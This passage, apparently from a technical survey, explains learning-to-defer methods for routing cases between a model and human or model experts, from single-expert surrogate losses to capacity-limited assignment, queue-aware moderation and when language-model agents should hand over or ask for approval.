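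*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) traces both the flattening and several related faults to one design choice, which is making labels and experts compete for the same outputs. Its loss separates them. For a single expert it is

−log q_y − λ · [t · log u + (1 − t) · log(1 − u)]

The softmax output q_y now runs over the labels only, u is the estimated chance that the expert is right, and t is 1 if she was right and 0 if not. The setting λ controls how fast the two parts learn relative to each other and doesn't change what they learn. The label scores get exactly the same updates as in ordinary training. (If both parts share the lower layers of a network, the expert's term can still affect those layers.)

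With λ = 1, this is the formula Narasimhan and colleagues used in 2022 to get estimates for their threshold method. The 2026 paper's contribution mostly concerns larger groups of experts. On CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose skills overlapped, its system was right on about 92% of images with 8, 16 or 32 experts, compared with 91% for the classifier alone. The accuracy of the asymmetric softmax, which had the fewest errors in Cao and colleagues' single-expert tests, fell from 86% with 8 experts to 78% with 32. The case for separating the two estimates is therefore strong when there are many experts, but the older losses don't have this particular problem with one expert and no fee.

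### What staged training can lose

The clinic lost 240 correct diagnoses in 1,000 because its developer trained the classifier without considering the doctor. Charusaie and colleagues studied how large this loss can be in general. In what they call staged learning, a developer first finds the classifier with the fewest errors, then finds the best router for it. Their bound on the loss uses VC dimension to measure how flexible the classifier and the router are. VC dimension is the largest number of cases that a type of model can label in every possible way. For example, a linear classifier with n inputs has a VC dimension of n + 1.

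With two labels and unlimited data, the worst-case gap Δ between staged and joint learning satisfies

1 / (d_H + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d_R / d_H

where d_H is the VC dimension of the classifier and d_R that of the router. The lower limit means that for any choice of model types with these dimensions, there is some population and some expert for which staged learning loses at least that much. The clinic's classifier has one input and a VC dimension of 2, so its worst case is at least a third of all patients, and the 24% it lost is well within that. For a linear classifier with 99 inputs, the lower limit is about 1%.

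The upper limit is harder to use because it holds for the most favorable model types with the given dimensions, and the loss for a developer's actual network may be larger. It is also uninformative unless the router is much simpler than the classifier. If both are linear with the same inputs, the limit is 100%. If the router has dimension 10 and the classifier has dimension 1,000, it is 1%. The limit is still useful for showing that a more flexible classifier gives up less accuracy on one group of patients to do well on another, and needs less information about the expert during training.

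Staged learning can work better when data is limited, because its classifier can also learn from cases that lack the expert's decision. Charusaie and colleagues prove a better error bound for staged learning when such cases are plentiful, provided the best possible classifier is of a type the developer can train. Their CIFAR-10 experiments are consistent with this explanation, since staged learning worked better there when expert decisions were scarce.

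### Choosing between joint and two-stage training

If the developer can't change the model, two-stage training is the only option, and the developer only has to choose how to fit the router. Comparing two estimates is the easiest method to inspect and lets the hospital change the fee at will. Training the router on the comparison is safer when the router's inputs include something that the model's confidence doesn't reflect, like the patient's age.

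For a developer who can retrain the model, the choice of approach depends first on the number of expert decisions available. If there are a few thousand or fewer, and many more cases with a correct answer but no expert decision, the staged approach is the better place to start unless the classifier is very simple.

Model capacity matters most when expert decisions are plentiful. A large network can usually learn both the adults' pattern and the children's, so joint training adds little. A linear model can't learn both, and neither can a large network if the developer retrains only its final layer, because what it can learn then depends on that layer's flexibility. A warning sign is a sizable group on which the model and the expert both do badly while the expert is excellent on everyone else. No router can help that group, but a classifier that leaves the other patients to the expert might.

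Mozannar and colleagues note that joint training can also leave the classifier weak on the cases it usually defers. If the hospital charges a fee for the reader's time and there are many possible labels, the developer should also train without the fee and apply it afterwards, or use a loss designed to avoid the smoothing. If both approaches are feasible, the developer can build both and compare their errors on held-out cases at the same number of deferrals.

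## Sharing cases among several people with limited time

So far the router has mostly had one person to defer to. A hospital with several readers also has to decide which of them gets each X-ray. The ideal rule extends easily: the case goes to whichever option, the model or one of the people, has the lowest expected error plus fee. For expert j, that total is

1 − P(Mⱼ = Y | x) + βⱼ

where Mⱼ is the expert's decision and βⱼ is the fee for that expert's time. In this invented example, the model is free, a general reader costs 0.05 per X-ray and a chest specialist costs 0.15:

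| X-ray | Model | General reader | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23 |

The specialist is the most accurate on both, but is worth the fee only on the second. The rule treats what each reader sees and each reader's current accuracy as fixed, although both can change.

### Training a router for several experts

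The softmax loss gains one output per expert. With K labels and J experts there are K + J outputs, and the loss that Verma and colleagues proved consistent is

−log q_y − (sum of log pⱼ over the experts j who were right)

At the optimum, expert j's output pⱼ is aⱼ / (1 + a₁ + … + a_J), where aⱼ is that expert's accuracy. To recover the accuracy, the developer divides pⱼ by 1 minus the sum of all the expert outputs, so a change in one expert's output affects every expert's estimate. Suppose two experts are right 60% and 90% of the time. Their best outputs are 0.24 and 0.36, and dividing each by 0.40 gives back 0.6 and 0.9. If training raises the second output to 0.41 and lowers the label outputs by the same total, the divisor falls to 0.35. The second expert's estimate becomes an impossible 1.17, and the first expert's rises to 0.69 although that expert's output hasn't changed.

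The one-vs-all loss adds a separate yes-or-no predictor for each expert, so an error in one estimate doesn't directly affect the others. In 2023, Verma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four simulated experts, one of whom always guessed. As the other three became more accurate, the softmax estimates for the guesser mostly got worse, while the one-vs-all estimates stayed good. On images of skin lesions and galaxies, the softmax system sometimes did worse than its classifier alone, which never happened with the one-vs-all system. With 20 identical experts on CIFAR-10, however, the softmax system was more accurate than the one-vs-all system despite its worse calibration.

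Separate predictors also need less data. Alves and colleagues point out that each one can learn from only the cases its expert decided, so the experts don't all have to review the same cases. But the researchers prefer a single predictor for the whole team, with the expert's identity as an input, because what it learns about one expert can help with another who has decided few cases.

### When one expert suits most cases

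A router can also learn to ignore most of the team. If a senior reader is the best choice for 80% of the training cases, a router that always picks her already does fairly well, and it may never learn which cases belong to a specialist. Cortes and colleagues call this expert imbalance. Their remedy changes the two-stage softmax loss from the previous section. With a score fₖ for each expert, the term that favors expert k becomes

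log (sum of exp((fⱼ − fₖ) / ρₖ) over all experts j)

The ordinary loss has ρₖ = 1 for every expert. Here the developer sets ρₖ roughly in proportion to the cube root of the number of training cases that favor expert k, then adjusts it on held-out data. An expert with eight times as many cases gets twice the ρ. When the scores are tied, doubling ρ halves each case's influence on the router, so the majority expert's cases outweigh the specialist's by four to one instead of eight to one.

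Giving experts different values of ρ can make the router prefer a less accurate one. Suppose two experts are right on 80% and 70% of some group of similar cases, and the first has twice the ρ. The loss on that group is then lowest when the router prefers the second expert. This is hard to reconcile with the consistency guarantee that Cortes and colleagues state for every positive ρ, and is a good reason to check the values of ρ on held-out cases.

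In one test on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, three simulated experts were each perfect on their own share of the categories (70%, 20% and 10%). The system trained with the ordinary loss sent the third expert 0.04% of the images, and the one trained with the new loss sent it 10%. The overall error rate fell only from 34.9% to 33.7%. On photographs of house numbers, it fell from 4.7% to 2.5%.

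A second test sent each of a set of mathematics and history exam questions to one of three language models of different sizes. When only errors counted, the ordinary router chose the largest model 99.6% of the time. A router that can't see the answers should do this if the largest model is the likeliest to be right on nearly every question. Cortes and colleagues treat it as a failure because the largest model was the best choice for only 82.2% of the questions, but that percentage comes from an oracle that picks the best model for each question. The similar losses also support the ordinary router's choices. Its loss was 0.438 and the new router's was 0.425, each with a standard deviation of 0.080.

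The evidence is better when the larger models carry higher fees. In that setting, the ordinary router sent everything to the smallest model and had a loss of 0.928, while the new router's loss was 0.813. Setting every ρ to one third, which makes no correction for imbalance, gave a loss of 0.884, so the correction accounts for only part of the gain.

### Asking more than one person

The simplest way to get several opinions is to defer to the top k experts. The router ranks the experts by estimated accuracy, the system asks the first k, and the majority decides. Whether this is worth paying for depends on how accurate the experts are, how similar their mistakes are and what they charge.

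If three readers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The two extra opinions prevent 0.096 errors per case, so they are worthwhile if the time each one takes is valued at less than 0.048 errors. The gain is much smaller if the readers all struggle with the same blurred images, and it disappears if they make identical mistakes. Extra opinions can also reduce accuracy. If the best reader is right 95% of the time and the other two 70%, again with independent mistakes, an equal vote is right only 88.9% of the time. To choose a group rather than one person, the router needs an estimate of how often the readers are wrong together as well as each reader's accuracy.

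Consulting a fixed number of people, k, also wastes time on easy cases and may bring in people who don't know the answer on hard ones. Verma and colleagues let the size of the group vary. They use conformal inference, which sets a cutoff on held-out cases so that a stated guarantee holds on new ones. In their method, the group is guaranteed to include the best expert on at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

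In their first version, the developer ranks the experts on each held-out case from highest to lowest estimated accuracy, then adds up the estimates from the top until the total includes every expert who was right. If the estimates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the first and third experts were right, the total is 2.2. The developer then finds the value that 90% of these totals don't exceed, with a small correction for sample size. On a new case, the system adds experts from the top until their total passes that value.

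The trouble is that low-ranked experts are sometimes right by luck. Each lucky guess raises the held-out total, so the groups become much too large. The second version admits an expert with estimated accuracy s when

s + β(s − κ) > 1 − λ

where the developer chooses β and κ, and computes λ from the held-out cases to limit how often the group leaves out someone it should include. Rearranged, this is just a minimum estimated accuracy that every member must reach.

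In the 2023 test, Verma and colleagues had ten simulated experts label CIFAR-10 images and varied how many of them reliably gave the right answer. When only one or two did, the groups chosen this way were right about 90% of the time. A fixed group of the top five was right less than 80% of the time, because the other members could outvote the reliable ones. With three or more reliable experts, the methods did equally well, since three votes are a majority of five.

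Verma and colleagues argue that consulting a single expert makes sense when each opinion must be paid for, as with a consulting fee, but that extra opinions add almost no burden if the system can message everyone at once. The second point holds only if the experts have time to spare. In a busy hospital, having three people read one X-ray delays the reading of two others.

### Why assigning cases one at a time fails

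Every rule so far assigns cases one at a time. If one reader is more accurate than the model and all her colleagues on every case, she gets them all. The table gives each reader's chance of being right in an invented example where two readers share four X-rays and each has time for two. The model is right only half the time on these X-rays, so all four should go to a person.

| X-ray | Ana | Ben | Ana's advantage |
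|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

Ana is the better reader for the first three X-rays but has time for only two. The best assignment gives her 2 and 3 and Ben 1 and 4, so the expected number of correct diagnoses is 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.90 + 0.75 = 3.40. A simpler method is to take the X-rays in order and give each to the best reader who still has time. Ana then gets 1 and 2 and Ben gets 3 and 4, for 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.55 + 0.75 = 3.15. This method does worse because it uses one of Ana's two places on X-ray 1, which Ben reads almost as well. If the X-rays had arrived in the opposite order, it would have happened to find the best assignment.

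A fee can also produce the right answer. If Ana's fee is 0.10 higher than Ben's, she is the better choice only for X-rays 2 and 3, and the system can again decide each case separately. But the right fee depends on the day's cases and on who is working. If Ana had time for three X-rays, a fee of 0.10 would wrongly keep the first one from her. Alves and colleagues raise this objection to training a router with a fixed fee per expert, since people have days off and work different shifts.

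Alves and colleagues assign a whole batch of cases together, such as one day's work. The system estimates the chance that each possible decision-maker would be right on each case. It then chooses the assignment with the highest total of these chances, giving every case exactly one decision-maker and nobody more cases than their limit. The limits are used only in this last step, so a change in the rota doesn't require retraining. When every case counts equally toward the limits, this is a standard assignment problem that computers solve efficiently. It gets harder if some cases take longer than others or the employer adds further rules. Alves and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and found no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds.

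### A test on fraud alerts

Alves and colleagues, who mostly work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tried this on the bank account applications described earlier. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these alerts among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application and on the first model's score, which made the analysts more realistic than most simulated experts. The training data had about 2,900 decisions per analyst and only one analyst's decision on each alert.

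In the test, the classifier and the nine analysts each had to take about a tenth of the alerts. The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts. As before, a missed fraud costs 1 and a false alarm costs 0.057. The two columns show the results when the first model flags 5% and 15% of honest applicants.

| Method | 5% flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
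| Classifier decides everything | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| One-vs-all, next-best analyst when one is full | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Team predictor, whole batch at once | 3.4 | 3.19 |

With more alerts, the one-vs-all method did no better than assigning them at random. The batch method clearly beat it in five of six combinations of alert rate and error costs. Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. In the sixth combination, where false alarms had a very low cost, the batch method was not clearly better than random assignment. The predictor of analysts' accuracy ranked their decisions no better than chance there, so it gave the solver no useful information.

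The comparison changed two things at once, because the winning method had both a shared predictor and batch assignment. We therefore can't tell how much of its advantage came from respecting the limits properly. The equal split is also artificial, since a real classifier can take any number of alerts. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a public dataset for further tests of this kind, with 50 simulated fraud analysts and limits on their work.

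Alves and colleagues also warn that a good router may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured accuracy would then drop below that of analysts with easier cases. An employer who judged performance by those figures would penalize the best analyst. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases and comparing people on those.

### Cases that wait in a queue

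Batch assignment needs the whole day's cases at the start. On a social platform, posts arrive all the time. Those sent for review have to wait, and people keep seeing the harmful ones in the meantime. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

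Platforms typically remove posts above one harm score, keep those below another and send the ones in between to a reviewer. Lykouris and Weng criticize this approach because the thresholds stay the same when the queue is long, and because a borderline score is a poor guide to where a reviewer can help. Suppose every post of one type does a harm of 0.1 an hour, while posts of a second type are equally likely to do a harm of 5 or a benefit of 3 an hour, so their average harm is 1. The first type is closer to the border, but removing all of it is the right decision even without review. Removing all of the second type loses an average benefit of 1.5 an hour per post, and only a reviewer can tell which posts to keep.

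Their rule multiplies this avoidable loss by how long people will keep viewing the post. If people view posts of the second type for ten hours, review can prevent a loss of 15. The system multiplies that number by a weight and sends the post for review only if the result is larger than the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With a weight of 0.2, it would send posts of this type while fewer than three were waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the system gives her a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how long that type takes to review.

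Lykouris and Weng prove that relying only on the model or only on people can make the average excess loss grow in proportion to the longest life of a post. Under their rule, the guaranteed upper limit on this loss grows only with the square root of that life, so a longest life 100 times as long raises the limit tenfold. They report that the rule also did substantially better in simulations than rules that ignore the queue. When the harm from each type of post is still unknown, another version of the rule reserves one place in the queue for a post whose review would improve later decisions, even if the post itself isn't worth reviewing. They assume in all versions that reviewers always judge correctly.

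*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (October 2026) applies the same concern to questions that a language model answers. The system incurs a penalty for each wrong answer, each review, and each period a question spends in the queue. It defers when the expected penalty for the model's error is greater than the penalty for a review plus the penalty for the extra waiting that one more question adds. As the queue grows, an error must be more likely before the system defers.

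The main experiments set a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each period of waiting. The expert had a 35% chance of finishing a question in each period. The formula is simplest in the last period, when no more questions will arrive. The system then defers if the model's chance of being right is below 0.69 with an empty queue, 0.52 with two questions waiting, or 0.35 with four. If the expert answered immediately, the threshold would always be 0.75.

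The experiments used recorded answers from small Qwen language models to mathematics and medical exam questions. The model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. The system had to learn from the expert's answers how accurate the model was at each level of confidence. The table gives the extra cost over 100,000 questions, compared with the best policy given those accuracies from the start. The two methods differ in whether they count the cost of waiting, and the second also stops deferring when the queue reaches its limit of eight.

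| Model and questions | Counts waiting | Ignores waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 35 | 71 |
| Qwen3-4B, medical exams | 40 | 5,248 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, school mathematics | 94 | 2,228 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, medical exams | 75 | 21,832 |

The difference is small in the first row because that model was right about 95% of the time, so it seldom deferred and the queue was nearly always empty. In the last row, ignoring the queue was as bad as giving about 22,000 more wrong answers.

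In a separate test on synthetic data, raising the expert's chance of finishing a question in each period from 20% to 100% raised the share of questions answered correctly from 77% to 99%, because the system could defer more of them. The experts in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* were simulated and always right, and they took no longer over hard questions than easy ones. Real reviewers probably take longer over questions that are difficult for a model. If so, deferring those questions would lengthen the queue more than it did in these experiments.

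## Deferring from language models and agents

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a short list of labels, so the number of possible answers is practically unlimited. The softmax surrogate gives each possible answer its own output, which isn't feasible with that many answers. Several answers to the same question can also be correct, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

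A long answer can also be wrong in only one place. If a model drafts a ten-sentence discharge summary with one wrong dose, sending the whole draft to a doctor makes her check all ten sentences to fix one.

Two-stage training still applies, because the router only has to choose who answers. The difficulty is estimating whether the model's answer is right.

### Signals that an answer may be wrong

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave each token it generated. Multiplying these gives the probability of the exact text, which falls with length. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36, and forty give 0.13. Averaging over tokens removes this effect but still measures how predictable the wording is, not whether the answer is true.

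In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari (2025) tested six scores of this kind on news summaries, with a small language model as the writer and a larger one as the expert. They averaged the system's loss over all deferral rates and compared it with the loss from deferring at random. The best score reduced the loss by 0.35%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The largest reduction any router could have achieved was 15.5%. A separate model trained to predict whether the expert would do better did not improve on random deferral either.

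*To Defer or Not to Defer?* measures confidence by how much sampled answers agree. Differences in wording don't affect this measure because the system counts equivalent answers together, which is easy when the answer is a number. For longer text, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. However, twenty samples take about twenty times as much computation as one, and a model that has learned something false may repeat it in all of them.

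A developer can also ask the model how confident it is, even when its provider doesn't release token probabilities. Shaikh cites 2022 research that found models' judgements of their own answers informative but imperfectly calibrated, so a stated 90% is better treated as a raw score than as a probability.

The remaining option is a verifier, which is a second model or a program that checks the finished answer. Verifiers are most useful where correctness can be tested, as with code that has to pass a set of tests. But a verifier can't run until the model finishes, so the system does all the computation even for answers it then discards.

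Shaikh tested a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 257 short programming tasks and fitted a predictor of success to running averages of three signals: the token's probability, its lead over the second-choice token, and the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The predictor's AUROC was 0.51 at the start of an answer, about the same as guessing, and 0.76 at the end. Entropy at a single moment was much less reliable. Failed answers had higher entropy than successful ones early on, but between 25% and 55% of the way through, the difference disappeared and briefly reversed.

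AUROC measures only how well a score ranks answers. Turning the score into a probability requires checked answers, which a live system gets only for the questions it defers. After a few lucky answers at one level of agreement, the system could overestimate the model's accuracy at that level and stop checking it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* prevents this by using a cautious lower bound on accuracy, so the system keeps deferring until it has enough evidence to stop. In a run of 100,000 questions, the bound is about 34% after 18 right answers out of 20, and about 81% after 450 out of 500.

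None of these signals measures the expert's accuracy. Much of the work on language models assumes that the expert is always right, or equally accurate on every question. Under either assumption, the ideal rule reduces to Chow's rule.

### When the answer is a span of text

Some language tasks have a fixed list of possible answers. In extractive question answering, the system marks the words in a passage that answer a question. The answer consists of a start position and an end position, and choosing each is an ordinary classification problem. Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024) used this structure to apply two-stage training almost unchanged in *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*.

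In the simplest version, each wrong position adds 1 to the loss, and using an expert adds a fee for each position. The best policy sums the expected losses for the start and end positions and picks the option with the lowest total. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of getting the start wrong and a 25% chance of getting the end wrong, for an expected loss of 0.55. An expert with error rates of 8% and 10% and a fee of 0.05 per position has an expected loss of 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28, so the question goes to the expert.

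With one expert, the training loss has the same form as Narasimhan and colleagues' loss for a frozen model, and Montreuil and colleagues prove that it is consistent.

The sum of the two position errors doesn't match the rate of wrong answers, because an answer is wrong whether one position is wrong or both are. Suppose one expert gets both positions wrong on 20% of questions, and another gets only the start wrong on 15% and only the end wrong on a different 15%. The first has a summed error of 0.40 and is right 80% of the time, while the second has a summed error of 0.30 and is right 70% of the time, so the rule selects the less accurate expert. Montreuil and colleagues assume that the two positions are independent given the question and passage, which excludes this example. But if a model misinterprets a question, it will probably get both positions wrong.

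The main model was Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model small enough for mobile devices. The experts were two ALBERT models trained for this task, and no people took part in the tests. The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers on three sets of questions and the computation needed for a 384-token input. Llama-3-8B was included only for comparison.

| Model | SQuADv1 | SQuADv2 | TriviaQA | Billions of operations |
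|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.9 | 35.0 | 41.3 | 374 |
| ALBERT-Base | 84.2 | 77.1 | 86.6 | 33 |
| ALBERT-XXL | 89.4 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 928 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 2,680 |

The trained router had a lower system loss than random assignment at every fee, and as fees rose it moved questions to options with lower fees. Montreuil and colleagues also report that the system was at least four times as efficient as Llama-3-8B, measured by computation per point of accuracy. But ALBERT-Base alone beats Llama-3-8B by at least 16 points with about an eightieth of the computation, which makes the system's efficiency gain less impressive. A builder with only extractive questions could send them all to ALBERT-Base and do without a router. Montreuil and colleagues keep Llama as the main model because it can also do other tasks.

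A simpler test used ALBERT-Base as the model and ALBERT-XXL as the only expert. With no fee for consulting the expert, the new router and three older ones all scored 84.2% on SQuADv1, the same as ALBERT-Base alone. Sending every question to the expert would have scored 89.4%. Once there was a fee, the new router had the best ratio of accuracy to cost. So the theory carries over to this task, but the experiments give little evidence of how much a builder would gain.

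### Deferring part of an answer

Rayan and Tewari's routers can defer part of an output to an expert. In token-level deferral, the router reads the input and the text so far, then decides whether the model or the expert writes the next token. The model continues from what the expert wrote. An early correction can prevent later mistakes, since a summary that starts with the wrong name will probably keep that error.

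The loss for each token is the system loss with the text so far added to the input. During training, the router learns to estimate the loss from deferring to the expert, so the system runs the expert only for the tokens it defers. Rayan and Tewari contrast this with an earlier rule that compares both models' confidence at every token and therefore has to run the expensive expert throughout.

Some experts can't fill in individual tokens but can finish an output the model has started. For these, the router picks one point in the output, and the expert writes everything after it. The multi-expert loss treats each possible handover point as a separate expert. Too many points make the router worse, and in the tests, allowing handovers only at more widely spaced points worked better than allowing them at every token.

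The table shows the percentage improvement over random deferral, averaged over deferral rates. The second task was to find a short round trip through 50 cities, with a neural network as the model and Gurobi, an optimisation program, as the expert.

| What the system defers | News summaries | Round trips |
|---|---|---|
| The whole output (best method) | 0.35 | 6.2 |
| Everything after one point | 2.4 | 11.5 |
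| Single tokens, by model confidence | 5.5 | – |
| Single tokens, by trained router | 7.6 | – |
| Upper limit | 15.5 | 100 |

On summaries, token-level deferral captured about half of the possible gain, and the gain from a single handover point is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The summary score also counts only words shared with a reference summary, in any order, so swapping the winner and the loser of an election would not lower the score.

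Neither expert was a person, and token-level deferral would suit a person badly, because she would have to read the text so far before supplying each word. Asking her to check one doubtful sentence or paragraph is more realistic. Rayan and Tewari suggest, as future work, a router that picks out such passages. Montreuil (2026) still lists partial deferral and token-level routing as ongoing work in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, a summary of his thesis.

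### Stopping now or later

An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in several steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. It can hand the task to an expert at any step. Comparing the agent's chance of success with the expert's is no longer enough to decide whether to hand over now, because the agent could also continue and hand over later if things go badly.

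Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, designed a method for deferring to a human specialist during a sequence of medical decisions. At each step, the method estimates whether deferring now would lead to a better outcome than waiting until the next step, allowing for possible deferrals after that. They criticize earlier methods for treating each decision separately and ignoring its later consequences.

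Shaikh works out the costs for a small "junior" model that can hand its task to a larger "senior" model. Let b be the current estimate of the chance that the junior's finished answer will be right, and q the chance that the senior's will be. Each junior step costs κ, a handover costs γ, and a wrong answer costs L. At step t of T, handing over costs

γ + (1 − q)L

and finishing without help costs

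(T − t)κ + (1 − b)L

Handing over is cheaper when

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

Shaikh's example has 40 steps, with q = 0.9, γ = 0.15, κ = 0.002 and L = 1. The threshold falls from 0.75 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828 at the first step to 0.75 at the last. If the junior starts with a 60% chance of success, the expected cost is 0.25 for handing over and 0.078 + 0.40 = 0.478 for finishing alone, so under this rule the junior hands over immediately.

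But the rule compares handing over now only with never handing over. Suppose one more step would raise the estimate to 90% with probability 0.625 and otherwise lower it to 10%. If the estimate rises, the junior should finish, with an expected loss of 0.076 + 0.10 = 0.176. If it falls, the junior should hand over, with a loss of 0.25. The expected loss from waiting is 0.002 + 0.625 × 0.176 + 0.375 × 0.25 = 0.206, which is lower than the loss from handing over now.

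To find the best policy, the developer works backward from the last step, checking at each one whether another step is worth its cost. Shaikh proves that the best policy is always a threshold on b, though the threshold can rise or fall over time. With the costs above and the informative signals in his simulation, the best threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.08 over the steps before the last, then jumps to 0.75 at the last step. The early thresholds are low because each step costs so little that the junior should nearly always wait for more evidence.

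### Simulated and real tests of the threshold

Shaikh's simulation used 40,000 artificial questions, with signals drawn from known distributions. The senior had a fixed 90% chance of answering correctly. The cost column includes junior steps and handovers but not errors.

| Policy | Right answers | Cost per question | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior only | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Senior only | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
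| Compare handing over now with never | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Allow for handing over later | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The simpler rule handed over 62% of questions at the first token, before much evidence was available. Both policies beat the simulated senior only because the senior was equally accurate on easy and hard questions. Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from that margin.

The accuracy of the estimates matters more than the choice of rule. Shaikh proves that, with the simpler threshold, errors in the estimate of b raise the expected cost at any step by at most L times their average size. When he made 30% of the junior's failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The handover rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, because these failures looked safe to keep.

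The test on real models was much narrower. The junior was the 1.5-billion-parameter coding model mentioned earlier, and the senior was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The junior solved 62.3% of the 257 tasks and the senior 80.9%. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the system handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the junior's answer. It solved 74.7% of all tasks. A system that let the junior finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over needed about 43% more tokens to reach the same accuracy.

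The system generated slightly fewer tokens in total than the junior working alone. But Shaikh counts tokens from both models equally, although the larger model has more than four times as many parameters and needs considerably more computation per token. The test also used one pair of models, one type of task and a fixed threshold, so the benefit of planning for a later handover is still untested on real models.

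The senior solved only 54 (56%) of the 97 tasks that the junior failed. A formula that sets q to the senior's 80.9% average therefore overstates the value of handing over the hardest tasks.

### Questions only the user can answer

An agent may also stop because its instructions are incomplete. For example, an agent buying equipment for a manager may not know the longest delivery time she will accept. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study this problem in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, using a modelled person who always answers correctly. In each period, the agent can search old records for the answer or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. It can ask the person a question at any point and keep working while it waits.

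Searching becomes less promising with each failure. If the answer is in the records with probability p, and a search finds it with probability α when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this falls from 30% for the first search to 21%, 14% and 8% for the next three. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

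An agent with other work to do can have more reason to ask early. Suppose it has three periods of unrelated work left, and the manager has an even chance of being available in each period. If the agent finishes that work before asking, the whole job takes five periods on average. If it asks at once and works while it waits, the average is 3.25. A rule based only on uncertainty would not account for this difference, because the agent is equally uncertain in both cases.

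Wang and colleagues also let the agent withdraw its question if a search succeeds first, so the person doesn't have to answer it. On 864 synthetic cases with three or four agents sharing one person, their method's average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. They assume the probabilities are known and that the person never gives a wrong or unclear answer.

### How often deployed agents ask

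In 2026, Anthropic published measurements from its coding agent, Claude Code. The sample was 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a figure caption reproduced by MarketNews. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Both rates rose with complexity, but the rate of clarification requests rose faster.

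These figures measure how often the agent stopped, but not whether it stopped at the right times. A high rate could mean that the agent recognizes difficult decisions, or that it asks about things it could have looked up. To judge the timing, researchers would need to know what would have happened without the question and how many mistakes the agent made when it didn't ask.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, according to Anthropic, new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. On Anthropic's public programming interface, some form of human oversight covered 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones.

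The reasons for stopping also differ from those in most deferral research. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information (21%) and to clarify vague requests (13%). When an agent asks which of two workable designs the user prefers, the user's choice determines which design is right, so she isn't more accurate than the agent in the ordinary sense.

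### Accuracy and authority

Every objective so far favors deferring when the expert is more likely to be right, or when deferring has a lower total loss once errors are counted. An agent may also have to defer because only a particular person is allowed to decide. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a manager would approve a payment, and the system loss is 1 for a wrong payment and 0.05 for asking her. Paying without asking has an expected loss of 0.01, which is lower than the loss from asking. The agent must still ask if company rules require her approval.

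Lacking authority also differs from not knowing a preference. An agent can search old orders to find out what delivery time the manager usually accepts. If it finds that she approved an identical payment last month, she is more likely to approve this one, but she still hasn't approved it.

A developer could add a penalty for acting without permission. If the penalty exceeds any possible benefit of not asking, the system asks every time, however confident it is. A simpler approach is to list the actions that need approval and apply the list before the router decides anything. The router can then handle the remaining cases, where accuracy is the right basis for deferring.

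*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures this kind of deferral by counting the actions that a system can't show to comply with a security policy. It assumes that a person would approve each one, so the person in this test only gives permission and can't correct mistakes.

One measure is the total number of approvals on successfully completed tasks, and another is the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals each. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes four without approval, three with one approval each and one with three approvals, and it fails the other two. It has completed 40% of tasks with no approvals, 70% with at most one and 80% with at most three, using six approvals in total. A planner that finds a compliant way to do the same work can reduce requests without reducing the person's authority.

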